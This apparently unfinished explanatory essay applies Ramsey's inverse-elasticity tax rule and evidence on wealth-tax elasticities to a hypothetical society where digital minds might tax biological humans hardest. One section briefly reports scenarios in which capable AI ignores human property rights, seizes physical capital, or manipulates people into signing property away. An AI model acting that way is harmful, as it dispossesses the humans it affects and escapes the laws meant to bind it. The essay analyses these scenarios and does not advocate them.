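# Inverse-elasticity taxation and biological humans as an immobile tax base

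## What situation does the question imagine, and which tax concepts does it need?

Inverse-elasticity taxation means charging higher tax rates on things whose quantity hardly changes when a government taxes them, and lower rates on things whose quantity changes a lot. It aims to raise a given sum with as little waste as possible. The idea comes from public finance, the branch of economics that studies taxes and public spending, and economists usually discuss it for ordinary goods such as food or fuel. The question here concerns a society in which most workers and most voters are digital minds. These are emulated human brains or artificial systems that run on computers, and anyone with the right hardware can copy and move them as data.

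Biological humans are a minority in this society. They cannot copy themselves or leave through a cable, and they live mostly on land and investments that they already own. Digital legislators, meaning lawmakers who are digital minds or who answer to an electorate made up mostly of digital minds, might look at those humans and see an ideal tax base. (A tax base is the thing a government charges a tax on, such as land, wages, wealth or persons.)

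### The imagined society

The most detailed picture of such a world is Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016). Hanson, an economist, works out what would follow if engineers could scan a human brain cheaply and run a working model of it on a computer. He calls the model an em, short for emulation. Once a firm has trained one em for a job, it can run a second for the price of the hardware. As long as the job pays more than the hardware costs, making another copy is profitable, and each copy lowers the wage a little. Hanson thinks almost all wages would end up within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities by the time copies of about a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs.

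Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, similarly conclude that if people keep producing digital minds until the wage equals the cost of one more, wages could fall towards the cost of keeping a machine running, which may be too little for a human to survive on. They expect the hardware for a digital mind to become far cheaper than the upkeep of a human brain and body.

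In Hanson's scenario, humans stop working for money. He compares them to today's retirees, who earn no wages and are rarely robbed or killed. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says humans are collectively rich and quickly getting richer, while ems crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while.

Accounts differ on how much of the world's wealth these retirees would own. The economist Bryan Caplan, criticising the book for Econlib (2016), describes humans as holding most of it while contributing nothing to production, which makes them "true rentiers", people who live on property rather than work. In Hanson's own summary, the human share falls while total human wealth rises. Both can be true at different dates. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that humans start with 90 percent of all wealth, that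 total wealth doubles every month, and that human wealth doubles only every two months because people spend part of their returns. After a year humans own 64 times as much as they did, but only about 1.4 percent of the total. A tax on humans would reach nearly all wealth in the first month, but a year later even a very heavy one would cover only a small part of the government's budget.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a bleaker version in his book *Superintelligence*. Most humans might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", surrounded by advanced technology that they cannot afford. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for a reading group on the book, quotes the passage at length but suggests that this outcome is unlikely. It says humans would do quite well if they had some capital, their numbers did not grow too fast, and nobody stole or manoeuvred too much of their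 property away from them. Heavy taxation is an obvious way for the last condition to fail, but the post does not discuss it.

This is a scenario, not a forecast. Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap, applies standard economics and other sciences to that assumption, and picks the remaining details because they seem most likely or keep the analysis simple. He warns that the fate of humans is harder to predict than the rest because they matter so little to the em economy. The tax question adds the assumption, which Hanson does not need, that a legislature answers mostly to digital voters and has ordinary powers to tax. He thinks giving each em one vote would work badly because ems are so easy to copy. He considers weighting votes by running speed instead, and cities that commit to choosing policies through betting markets on the policies' effects.

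The scenario also requires that digital minds can own property, because otherwise they would have no wealth to compare with human wealth. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues for giving AI systems the right to earn wages, make contracts, and hold stocks, bonds and land as people do.

### Taxation as opposed to seizure

Some writers expect humans to lose their property by much cruder means than taxation. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how a separate AI economy might conflict with the human one over energy, land and minerals, and how sufficiently capable AI might then ignore human property rights and take all physical capital. The paper sets that case aside because no redistribution policy would matter in it. *On Owning Galaxies* similarly argues that AI that respects property in name only could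 surely find some legally binding way to get people to sign everything away.

If either of these is right, tax theory has nothing to add. The argument examined here needs a milder world, where legislators pass tax laws, courts apply them to everyone within their terms, and humans keep whatever the tax leaves. That is still compatible with humans losing a great deal. The worry has come up in public in just this form. In an online debate about whether property rights would protect people once AI systems did all the work, one participant asked how anybody could pay land taxes to AIs that were "radical Georgists", when a single flat could hold several hundred server racks. (Others answered that people's investments would grow faster than the tax.)

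Georgists follow the nineteenth-century political economist Henry George, who wanted governments to tax the value of land but not anything built on it. According to the essay *Does Georgism Work?*, the goal is to take as close to 100 percent of the land's rental value as possible, though most Georgists seem to regard 85 percent as reasonable in practice.

Several hundred racks is a lot for an ordinary flat, since a standard rack covers about 0.7 square metres of floor, excluding aisles, but the argument also works with thirty. Suppose digital firms would pay 100 a year for the land under the flat, and the human who owns it and lives there has an income of 60 a year from shares. At 85 percent, the tax is 85 a year, which is more than her income. The tax is based on what the highest bidder would pay, even though the land brings her no cash while she lives on it. She has to let or sell the site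 and move somewhere that digital firms do not want.

Some plans to protect people from automation also use the same tax. Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism* describes a 2021 proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to tax large firms and the unimproved value of land and distribute the proceeds as a universal dividend. A human who owned little land would gain under that plan. Whether a land tax ruins people therefore depends a good deal on who receives the money.

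### One market, with and without a response

Suppose a town has 100 identical plots of land, and nobody can add or remove any. If the yearly price of a plot is *P*, users want 200 − *P* plots. They want exactly 100 plots when the price is 100, so the market rent is 100. The town also has a market for units of computing capacity, with the same demand. Suppliers offer *P* units if they keep *P* per unit, so this market also settles at 100 units and a price of 100. Now suppose the government puts a tax of 40 on either each plot or each unit of computing.

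| | Tax of 40 on land | Tax of 40 on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity, before and after | 100, then 100 | 100, then 80 |
| Users pay per unit | 100 | 120 |
| Owners or suppliers keep per unit | 60 | 80 |
| Revenue | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| Total loss to users and owners | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| Loss beyond the revenue | 0 | 400 |

Elasticity is the percentage by which a tax base changes when its price, or the share its owner keeps after tax, changes by one percent. Suppliers of computing keep 20 percent less and offer 20 percent fewer units, so the elasticity of their supply is 1. Landowners keep 40 percent less but the number of plots does not change, so the elasticity of land supply is 0.

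The 400 in the last row is the deadweight loss, which is what taxpayers lose beyond the revenue collected because people change their behaviour to avoid the tax. It comes from the 20 units of computing that are no longer supplied. Users valued those units at between 100 and 120 each, and supplying them would have cost between 80 and 100. The gap averages 20 per unit, so the loss on 20 units is 400. Nobody, including the government, receives that money. The land tax causes no such loss, because no plot disappears and every user who wanted one at 100 still has it. Asterisk gives the same reason for the Georgist preference for land taxes: taxes on income, capital and goods change behaviour, but the supply of land stays the same.

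The incidence of a tax is who ends up poorer because of it, which may not be whoever pays the government. In the land market, owners bear the whole tax, even if tenants are legally required to pay it. Tenants would still be willing to pay only 100 in total for a plot, so they would pay 40 to the government and offer the owner 60. The owner would accept because he has no better use for the plot. In the computing market, users pay 20 more per unit and suppliers keep 20 less, so they split the tax evenly.

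The government could raise the same 3,200 as the computing tax by charging 32 per plot of land, which would cause no deadweight loss. Moving the tax from computing to land would leave users and suppliers of computing a combined 3,600 better off and landowners 3,200 worse off, for an efficiency gain of 400. The 3,200 shifted onto landowners is eight times that gain, but a legislature that looks only at deadweight loss does not count it as a cost. If the landowners are humans living on their rents, they may lose a third of their income even though the land tax causes no deadweight loss.

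Land income in this example is pure economic rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use. The plots would be there whether the rent was 100, 60 or 1. Houses, by contrast, have to be built and replaced. Suppose an owner spends 1,000 on a house that brings in 50 a year, and people invest in houses only if they expect at least 5 percent. The 50 is then a normal return, just enough to make someone invest. A tax that takes 30 of it leaves a return of 2 percent. The existing house would remain, but nobody would replace it when it wore out. A tax of 30 on the ground rent has no such effect. The distinction also applies to financial wealth, which matters for humans who live on shares in the em economy. Part of a company's profit may be the return that investors required before they would pay for its machines, and part may come from a monopoly or a favorable site.

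A lump-sum tax causes no waste because the taxpayer cannot change the amount by any action. A poll tax, a flat charge on every adult, comes close. *And taxes shall have no dominion* (2018), a blog post on what makes a good tax, argues that a poll tax is hard to evade and discourages hardly anything useful, since few people would take it into account when deciding to have children. The post still rejects the tax because a flat sum cannot raise much revenue without badly hurting the poor. The argument about having children is weaker for digital minds, because a mind that can decide this afternoon whether to run ten copies or a thousand will take a charge per head into account.

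### The argument in premises

With these terms, we can state the case for taxing humans hardest in four lines. "Hardest" means at the highest rates, even if humans don't supply most of the revenue.

1. A government that wants to raise a given revenue with the least deadweight loss should set higher rates on bases with lower elasticity.
2. Biological humans, and the land and wealth they hold, are less elastic than digital minds and what digital minds hold.
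3. Digital legislators want to raise revenue with the least deadweight loss.
4. Therefore digital legislators will tax humans and their assets at the highest rates.

The first line states the inverse-elasticity rule, a theorem that holds only under certain conditions, which have to be checked against this particular society. The claim about humans covers several things that may respond differently to a tax, including a person's body, her labour, the land under her flat, and her shares, which a broker can sell in a second wherever she lives. It also assumes that a tax on an inelastic asset would fall on humans, although digital minds may own land too. The third line describes digital legislators as having a single aim, with no concern for the welfare of the people they tax, no promises to keep and no lobby to please. The conclusion depends on all of these premises, so each needs its own test.

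## What does the inverse-elasticity rule say, and when does it hold?

The first premise in the case for taxing humans hardest goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. The economist A. C. Pigou had asked him which tax rates leave people best off when a government must raise a fixed sum by taxing only goods, and every such tax changes what people buy. Ramsey took up this question in *A Contribution to the Theory of Taxation* (1927), where he assumed competitive markets and set aside how the burden should fall on rich and poor.

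### Ramsey's two results

Ramsey's general answer is that, if the sum to be raised is small, taxes should reduce the production of every taxed good by the same proportion, so that people end up with, for example, 1 percent less bread and 1 percent less cloth. (Strictly, these are the reductions that would follow if people got enough money back to make up for the tax, so that only relative prices changed.) The rates that achieve this can look strange. Stiglitz (2014), in *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation*, quotes Ramsey's example of sugar and damsons, which are sour plums that people cook with sugar. A sugar tax might cut purchases of damsons by a larger proportion than purchases of sugar, and the government would then have to subsidise damsons to make the two reductions equal.

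The inverse-elasticity rule is a special case that holds for small taxes on goods whose demand and supply do not depend on each other's prices. The tax on each good, as a percentage of its price, should then be proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of its demand and supply elasticities (one divided by each), so a low elasticity on either side means a high rate. Ramsey added that if any good is absolutely inelastic, in supply or in demand, "the whole of the revenue should be collected off it", in a passage reproduced by the land-tax campaigners at Prosper Australia. Pigou repeated this in his own textbook, and Gaffney (2008), in *A.C. Pigou on Supply, Demand, and Taxation*, quotes him as concluding that the tax rate on every other commodity "must be nil". That is stronger than the premise needs, since if biological humans really were perfectly inelastic, efficiency would require them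 to pay for the whole government.

The special case follows from the general one by simple arithmetic. Suppose the government wants the quantity of some good to fall by 2 percent. If the demand elasticity is 1, buyers have to pay 2 percent more before they buy 2 percent less. If the supply elasticity is also 1, sellers have to keep 2 percent less before they supply 2 percent less. The tax is the gap between what buyers pay and what sellers keep, so it has to be 4 percent. Now let the supply elasticity be 0.1. Sellers have to keep 20 percent less before they cut supply by 2 percent, and the tax has to be 22 percent. In general, with demand elasticity *D* and supply elasticity *S*, a proportional fall of *x* takes a tax of

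*x* × (1/*D* + 1/*S*).

Since *x* is the same for every good, the rates differ only because the sum in brackets differs. When supply is completely fixed, as with the town's plots of land, no tax reduces the quantity, and the formula sets no limit on the rate.

### The rule for a human base and a digital base

A shorter derivation adds up deadweight losses. It uses one elasticity for each base, *e*, the percentage by which the base shrinks for each percentage point of tax. In the computing market described earlier, a 40 percent tax reduced the quantity by 20 percent, so *e* was 0.5. Where owners bear the whole tax, *e* is the elasticity of supply.

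Take a base worth *B* and a tax rate *t*. The base shrinks by the fraction *e* × *t*, so activity worth *e* × *t* × *B* disappears. As with the lost units of computing, the gain forgone averages half the tax, which makes the loss

½ × *e* × *t*² × *B*.

For the computing market, this is ½ × 0.5 × 0.16 × 10,000, or 400, the same figure as before.

If the government raises the rate on one base slightly, revenue rises in proportion to *B* and the loss rises in proportion to *e* × *t* × *B*, so each extra unit of revenue wastes *e* × *t*. If this waste is higher on one base than on another, the government can lower the first rate, raise the second, and collect the same revenue with less waste. Such changes stop reducing waste only when *e* × *t* is the same for every base. If that common value is *k*, each rate equals *k* divided by the elasticity of its base, which is the inverse-elasticity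 rule. Because *e* × *t* is also the share by which a base shrinks, all bases shrink by the same proportion, as Ramsey found.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human and digital bases are worth 100 each, that their elasticities are 0.1 and 2, and that the government needs to raise 21. Dividing each base by its elasticity gives 1,000 for humans and 50 for digital minds. These add up to 1,050, so *k* is 21 / 1,050, or 0.02. The human rate is then 0.02 / 0.1, or 20 percent, and the digital rate is 0.02 / 2, or 1 percent.

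| | Inverse-elasticity rates | Uniform rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on the human base | 20% | 10.5% |
| Rate on the digital base | 1% | 10.5% |
| Humans pay | 20 | 10.5 |
| Digital minds pay | 1 | 10.5 |
| Human base shrinks by | 2% | about 1% |
| Digital base shrinks by | 2% | 21% |
| Total deadweight loss | about 0.21 | about 1.16 |

The revenue figures apply each rate to the original 100, ignoring base shrinkage. To raise 21 after shrinkage, a government would have to charge slightly more than the table shows, with rates of 20.4 percent and 1.02 percent under the rule, or about 12 percent under a uniform rate. The losses would then be about 0.22 under the rule and 1.52 under the uniform rate, so the correction strengthens the case for unequal rates.

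Unequal rates avoid about 0.95 units of waste. Humans pay 9.5 units more than under a uniform rate and digital minds pay 9.5 less, so the government shifts ten units of tax for every unit of waste it avoids. The saving depends heavily on the human elasticity, which is a guess. If that elasticity is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the rates become 16.8 percent for humans and 4.2 percent for digital minds, and the saving drops to about 0.5.

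### What the rule takes for granted

Ramsey established his general result for a small revenue, or for demand and supply curves that are straight lines. The simple formula can be badly wrong when the government needs a lot of revenue and the inelastic base is small. If the human base in the example shrinks to 2 and the digital base grows to 198, with everything else unchanged, the formula gives a human rate of 176 percent. No government can collect that, and even if it took everything the humans had, it would still need 19 of its 21 from digital minds, at a rate of about 9.6 percent. The human share here is roughly what it is after a year in the earlier illustration, where humans own 1.4 percent of all wealth. Humans could still face the highest rate, but nearly all the waste in the tax system would come from the way it taxed digital minds.

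The simple rule also holds only when there are no cross-effects, where a tax on one base changes the size of another. Cross-effects are likely here because human shareholders would finance some of the hardware that digital minds rent. If a tax made those shareholders save less, hardware would become scarcer and the digital base would shrink too. The example above leaves out that loss.

Rents complicate the rule further. As *The Ramsey Rule Revisited* points out, the usual textbook version, with demand elasticities only, normally applies where the cost per unit is constant, which leaves producers no surplus to tax. Stiglitz gives a formula, from his work with Partha Dasgupta, for the case where there are rents and the government already takes a share *r* of them. Each rate is then proportional to

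1/*D* + (1 − *r*)/*S*.

For example, two goods might both have a demand elasticity of 1, while one has a supply elasticity of 1 and the other of 0.1. With no tax on rents, the sums of their inverse elasticities are 2 and 11, so the good in inelastic supply is taxed at 5.5 times the rate of the other. If the government takes all rents, both sums are 1 and the rates are equal, because a tax on the good in inelastic supply would mostly lower rents that would have gone to the government anyway.

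So a legislature that taxes rents directly has much less reason to tax other things because they are in fixed supply. Stiglitz advises taxing rents first and using distorting taxes only afterwards. Outside land, though, much profit is a mix of rent and reward for effort. A government cannot tell the two apart, and taxing profits at 100 percent would discourage the effort.

Stiglitz also points out that Ramsey's model leaves out the differences between people that make taxes on goods necessary. The model has only one kind of person, and if everybody is identical, the government can charge everyone the same lump sum instead of taxing goods. Governments avoid lump-sum taxes only because some people are too poor to pay them.

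If digital legislators wanted only to avoid waste, they would go beyond a 20 percent tax on human assets and put a flat charge on every living human, as high as each could pay, because people can't avoid such a charge by changing their behavior. If they hold back because some humans are poor, they have an aim besides efficiency, and the third premise of the argument is false.

### From goods to groups of people

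Ramsey ranked goods for a single consumer who buys all of them and pays every tax. If the government moves a tax from cloth to salt, he pays more tax on salt and less on cloth, and he keeps whatever the change saves in waste. In the human and digital example, humans pay 9.5 more and digital minds pay 9.5 less. A legislature can call that an improvement only if it holds that a unit gained by a digital mind fully makes up for a unit lost by a human. Ramsey's theorem does not support that judgement, because it involves no comparison between people.

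Economists have a version of the rule for groups of customers. In 1956 Marcel Boiteux worked out how a public utility with large fixed costs should set its prices, apparently without knowing Ramsey's result. An electricity company that sold every unit at the cost of producing one more could never pay for its grid. It has to charge some customers more than that, and it does the least damage by charging more to those who will hardly cut their use. Under this scheme, called Ramsey–Boiteux pricing, the margin as a share of the price is inversely proportional to the customer's elasticity. Suppose a unit costs 10 cents to produce, and businesses have an elasticity of 2 and households 0.5. If the margin is 5 percent of the price for businesses, it should be 20 percent for households. Businesses then pay about 10.5 cents per unit and households 12.5 cents.

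This works because each customer has a meter and it is hard to resell power to the neighbours. For a tax on human-held assets to work, the government must similarly know which owners are human, and humans must be unable to pass their assets to a digital partner who registers them in its own name and hands back the income. If the government cannot tell human owners from digital ones, it cannot apply the unequal rates in the table and is left with the uniform rate and its larger loss. Stiglitz gives much the same reason why real tax systems put many different products under a single rate. Fine distinctions cost money to enforce, and every seller has an incentive to get his product into the low-tax class.

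Stiglitz notes that a monopolist selling several products would set prices in the pattern the inverse-elasticity rule prescribes, because it too earns most from customers who cannot easily do without what it sells. He adds that a government, unlike a monopolist, would care how the prices affected different people. A legislature that taxed humans more because they could not escape the tax, without considering how the tax affected different people, would be acting like the monopolist.

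But legislators could tax humans without naming them. Only biological humans buy food and medicine, and they will cut back on almost anything else first. If digital minds buy nothing that is as hard to give up, Ramsey's rule would put the highest rates on food and medicine, and those taxes would fall only on humans. A digital partner couldn't help a human avoid them, because she would still have to buy food. Stiglitz calls Ramsey's recommendations "distinctly unpleasant" because necessities tend to have low elasticities and poor people spend much of their money on them. A food tax still takes from one group to spare another, so it requires the same judgement about whose losses count.

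### How later theorems narrowed the rule

Two later results limit Ramsey's 1927 rule. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees put his problem into a model of a whole economy, where the government can tax every good but cannot use lump-sum taxes. Stiglitz explains that Ramsey's equal reductions still held at the margin, even when the government raised a large revenue. But supply elasticities dropped out of the formula. Diamond and Mirrlees assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output, and under that assumption firms earn no rents and supply is in effect infinitely elastic. The argument about humans relies most on supply elasticities, because the number of people and plots is fixed. Without supply elasticities, the formula depends on how far buyers cut back, which leads to taxes on food and medicine rather than on people or property as such.

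Diamond and Mirrlees also showed that, in their model, taxes should not distort how firms produce things, which is called the production efficiency result. Suppose a firm can do a job with computing that costs 100 or with older machines that cost 110. A 20 percent tax on computing raises its cost to 120, so the firm switches to the older machines. The government then collects nothing from the tax, and the job uses 10 more in resources than necessary. A tax on the finished product would not have changed the firm's choice of method.

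In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply this to proposals for taxing AI. They advise against taxing computing and robots that businesses use in production, as long as humans still do most of the consuming, and prefer to tax AI services when a final customer buys them. Digital legislators would presumably welcome this argument, but it protects human property just as well. A surcharge on human-owned data centres would favour other data centres even where the human-owned ones produced more cheaply, which is the kind of distortion the theorem shows should be avoided.

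The result has limits. Petrol is an input to driving, and a government that cannot observe the value of each trip may do best to tax petrol, even though this interferes with production. Computing could be similar in a society of digital minds, because the same processor runs a digital mind while it works and while it enjoys itself. If tax officials cannot tell work from enjoyment, a tax on computing may be the only way to tax what digital minds consume.

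The other result dates from 1976, when Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz asked whether a government that can already tax income at rising rates should also tax some goods more than others. They found that it should not, on the main condition that how much people work does not affect how they divide their spending among goods. This condition is known as separability. Their model also assumes that people differ in what they can earn but not in their tastes, so everyone with the same income buys the same basket. Suppose the government abolishes a special tax on bread and raises the income tax at each level of income by exactly what people at that level used to pay in bread tax. Everyone pays the same amount as before, and the reward for earning more is unchanged. But the tax no longer raises the price of bread relative to other goods, so people can choose a basket they like better for the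 same money. The income tax can therefore do everything the special tax did, with less waste.

Korinek and Lockwood treat this theorem as the main reason why economists today advise governments to tax most goods at one rate. They add that the condition fails for certain goods but is widely regarded as a fair approximation for most. It has a corollary for savings too. Spending next year is in effect another good, so a tax on the normal return to savings is a special tax on later spending, and the same reasoning rules it out. (Stiglitz thinks economists have made far too much of this corollary, partly because much income that looks like a return on capital is really wages or rent.)

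The theorem fits a mixed society of humans and digital minds badly, because a human and a digital mind with the same income would buy very different things. If the government abolished a food tax and raised the income tax to match, digital minds would pay more income tax without saving anything on food, so the swap would no longer be neutral. Special taxes on particular goods could therefore be justified, but this doesn't show that they are. In Stiglitz's example, if only the more productive people eat chocolate ice cream and the rest eat vanilla, a tax on chocolate reaches people whom the income tax cannot identify. Similarly, buying food reveals that the buyer is biological. Whether that is a reason to tax her more or less depends on what else legislators believe about biological people, such as how much they own and how little they can earn.

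### When wages stop paying for government

Korinek and Lockwood nevertheless expect Ramsey's ideas to make a comeback. They consider a first stage in which AI does nearly all the work while humans remain the main consumers. In their model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of total output, is

*s* / (1 + *v* × *s*),

where *s* is labour's share of output and *v* is the elasticity of labour supply. If *v* is 0.5 and labour earns two thirds of output, the limit is half of output. Once labour's share drops below about 29 percent, no labour tax can raise a quarter of output, which is roughly what taxes bring in today in the United States.

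Consumption taxes then have to take over, at much higher rates than people are used to. Korinek and Lockwood argue that the fear of discouraging work currently holds taxes down, and that taxing nearly all goods at the same rate does little harm while taxes are moderate. But deadweight loss grows with the square of the rate, so doubling the rate quadruples the loss. At high enough rates, it becomes worth correcting for goods that escape the tax and for work that people do for themselves. In their example, a uniform consumption tax raises the price of a dishwasher but does not tax the time a person spends washing dishes, so too many people wash by hand. The government can partly correct this with higher taxes on goods that go with time-consuming activities.

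This revived Ramsey taxation is mostly about evening out distortions, and only its advice on rents is about taxing whatever cannot respond. It could even disadvantage digital minds. A digital mind that needs its accounts done can run a copy of itself for an hour and pay no tax on the service. This is untaxed home production, like washing up by hand, but on an enormous scale. Because computing is used together with this untaxed time, Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning implies that the government should tax computing for private use more heavily, whereas the simple two-base example set the digital rate at 1 percent.

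Korinek and Lockwood's model also treats AI as capital, which earns no wages. Digital minds in Hanson's scenario do earn wages, so labour income would be huge, but how much of it a government could tax depends on how far their wages exceed their running costs. If a copy earns 105 and costs 100 to run, a 10 percent wage tax leaves it with 94.5, and nobody will run it until pay rises or hardware gets cheaper. When wages are that close to running costs, a wage tax would simply reduce the number of workers, and Korinek and Lockwood's conclusion would hold for a different reason. But Hanson expects wages anywhere up to about four times the cost of the hardware. Near the top of that range, most of a digital worker's pay would be left after running costs, and the ordinary income tax could still raise plenty of revenue.

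Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on rents become more valuable when labour taxes do fade. Besides land, they list radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, deposits of rare earths, and datasets that nobody can reproduce. Digital minds could easily own most of these. Korinek and Lockwood also warn against treating a supply that is fixed for now as permanently fixed. Known deposits of rare earths cannot grow quickly, but a heavy tax may stop people looking for new ones.

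Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that finely differentiated taxes would be worthwhile, though he admits that it is hard to be sure. He argues that if AI makes society very rich, a low consumption tax will fund the government and cause little distortion. The same reasoning weakens the case for taxing humans at a higher rate. If the government in the two-base example needs 2.1 instead of 21, the inverse-elasticity rates fall to 2 percent for humans and 0.1 percent for digital minds, and the saving in waste over a uniform rate falls from about 0.95 to less than 0.01. Humans would pay 0.95 more than under the uniform rate, or about a hundred units of extra tax for each unit of waste avoided.

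## Are biological humans an inelastic tax base?

The second premise compares how strongly humans and digital minds respond to taxes. The elasticities in the two-base example, 0.1 for the human base and 2 for the digital base, were both guesses. Nobody can measure the digital elasticity yet. There is a fair amount of evidence on the human one, and it depends a great deal on whether the government taxes a person, her land or her shares.

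### A person, a plot and a portfolio

People have few ways to avoid a tax on the person, such as a poll tax on biological residents. They can move away, live in hiding or, if the technology exists, have their brains scanned and stop being biological. As a group, they can also have fewer children. All of these responses except moving are slow or drastic.

Land cannot move or multiply, and it is very hard to hide, but the tax base here is only the land that humans hold, which can shrink quickly if they sell. Suppose a plot brings in 100 a year and the government takes 40 of it from human owners only. The plot is then worth 60 a year to its human owner and 100 a year to a digital mind. Both gain from a sale at any price between those two values, so the human sells and the government collects nothing. The owner could also avoid the tax by putting the plot into a company, if the law treats the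 company as the owner. Taxing every owner would prevent both forms of avoidance, but the tax would no longer be specific to humans.

A shareholder has more options. She can save less, buy something exempt, set up a holding company, or open an account abroad and not report it. If the tax depends on where she lives, moving her shares should not help her in principle, but Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2020) point out in *Taxation and Migration*, a review of research on how people and wealth respond to taxes, that this holds only if the tax office can see everything she owns. In practice, governments find such taxes hard to enforce across borders. Kleven, Landais and colleagues therefore expect capital to be more mobile than people, who often have strong attachments to particular places.

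### How readily people move

The clearest evidence on people comes from a Danish tax scheme for highly paid foreigners. Those who signed contracts for work in Denmark after 1 June 1991 could pay a flat income tax of about 30 percent for up to three years, instead of an average of about 55 percent. To qualify, they had to earn more than a threshold near the 99th percentile of Danish earnings. *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2013) compares foreigners above the threshold with those just below it. The sizes of the two groups had moved in parallel for ten years before the scheme, but afterwards the higher-earning group doubled relative to the other.

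A foreigner on the scheme kept about 70 of every 100 earned instead of 45, which is 56 percent more. If a 56 percent gain doubles the number of people, the elasticity is about 1.8, and the study's own estimates lie between 1.5 and 2. These figures are close to the elasticity guessed for digital minds.

Danes who had lived abroad for at least three years could also use the scheme, but very few came home for it. The 2020 review puts their elasticity at 0.02. It reports the same pattern for top footballers in Europe, with an elasticity of about 1 for foreign players and 0.15 for players in their own country. For the most productive inventors in eight rich countries, the figures are about 1 for foreigners and 0.03 for those in their own country.

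So the premise looks right for people who live where they are citizens. But part of the gap between foreigners' and natives' elasticities comes from the sizes of the two groups, as Kleven and colleagues explain. Suppose a country has 1,000 foreign and 100,000 native high earners, and a tax cut brings in 500 of each from abroad. The foreign group grows by 50 percent and the native group by 0.5 percent, although the same number of people moved. Humans in a city of digital minds might resemble the foreign group. If only a thousand live there and billions live elsewhere, a few hundred arrivals or departures would be a large percentage change.

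Mobility also depends on the type of person. In sports and entertainment, the number of foreigners in Denmark above the threshold rose more than fivefold, while in all other industries it less than doubled. A footballer's skills are worth as much in Madrid as in Copenhagen, and so are a rentier's shares, which suggests that humans who live on property would leave quickly. But the review also cites a study of Swiss cantons that found differences in inheritance taxes had little effect on where retired people chose to live. This may be the closest available evidence for Hanson's retiree-like humans. Research on the 400 richest Americans suggests that the very rich respond more strongly.

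If leaving were the only response, the tax rate that raised the most revenue would be 1 / (1 + *η*), where *η* is the elasticity of the number of taxpayers. If *η* is 0.02, that rate is 98 percent. But the formula leaves out a lot, because people who stay can still earn less, save less or hide what they have.

### How wealth responds

The humans in the scenario have no wages to tax, so studies of wealth taxes are more relevant than studies of footballers. Sweden unexpectedly abolished its wealth tax in 2007, when the rate was 1.5 percent above a threshold. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the repeal made wealthy people 30 percent less likely to leave the country. Few were leaving even before the repeal, so a one-point increase in the tax lowers the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2 percent in the long run. Two earlier Danish reforms gave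 similar results.

We need to convert such figures to compare them with the two-base example. If wealth earns 4 percent a year, a 1 percent wealth tax is equivalent to a 25 percent tax on the return. Dividing 2 percent by 25 percent gives 0.08, close to the guess of 0.1 for humans.

Migration accounts for less of the lost revenue than the reactions of people who stay. For each extra dollar that a higher Swedish wealth tax would raise if nobody reacted, Jakobsen and colleagues calculate that the government would lose 22 cents through migration, including other taxes the emigrants would have paid. It would lose another 54 cents because people who stay save less, invest differently, or avoid and evade the tax. The 54-cent figure draws on *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2020), which studied Denmark, where one of the world's highest wealth taxes was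 sharply reduced from 1989. It found that the very wealthy reacted more strongly than the moderately wealthy.

Swiss responses are larger still. Every canton sets its own wealth tax, and Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, found that a one-percentage-point cut raised reported wealth by at least 43 percent after six years. They also compared Lucerne, which halved its tax in 2009, with Bern, which cut its own by only about 14 percent after narrowly rejecting a larger reform. The response in Lucerne was equivalent to a 187 percent rise in reported wealth per percentage point. People moving in accounted for about 24 percent of that response, rising house prices for 21 percent and extra saving for 6 percent at most. The remaining half or so came from financial assets of people who had not moved. Swiss banks do not report these assets to the tax office,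 and the most plausible explanation is that residents started declaring money they had hidden.

Iacono and Smedsvik (2023), in *Behavioral responses to wealth taxation*, studied a municipal tax cut in Bø, Norway. According to the Cato Institute's summary of that research, also titled *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation*, a one-point cut raised average taxable wealth there by 60 percent.

| Place | What responds | Change per point of wealth tax | Elasticity if wealth earns 4% |
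|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Number of wealthy taxpayers | 2% | 0.08 |
| Denmark, richest 1% | Taxable wealth | 25% | 1.0 |
| Swiss cantons | Reported wealth | 43% | 1.7 |
| Bø | Taxable wealth | 60% | 2.4 |

The Danish figure comes from Brülhart and colleagues' comparison of studies and covers eight years. The last column is a rough conversion, since a higher return on wealth would raise all the elasticities in it. The cantons and Bø are small, and some of the wealth they gained probably came from neighbours, a shift that a continent-wide tax would not cause. Rising house prices also inflate the Lucerne figure, because they increase measured wealth without any response by the owner.

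Another problem is that wealth can move from one tax base to another. If a shareholder moves savings into a company, she reports less wealth but the company may pay more tax, so the fall in her reported wealth overstates the government's loss of revenue. The economist Wojciech Kopczuk regards such interactions between tax bases as a remaining weakness of research on taxable income, and the same concern applies to research on wealth.

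Even so, an elasticity of 1 seems a better guess than 0.1 for human financial wealth. In the two-base example, the inverse-elasticity rates would then be 14 percent for humans and 7 percent for digital minds, instead of 20 and 1. The reduction in waste compared with a uniform rate would fall from about 0.95 to about 0.18. At the Swiss figure of 1.7, the rates would be about 11 and 10 percent, and there would be little reason to tax the two groups differently.

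### Norway's departing millionaires

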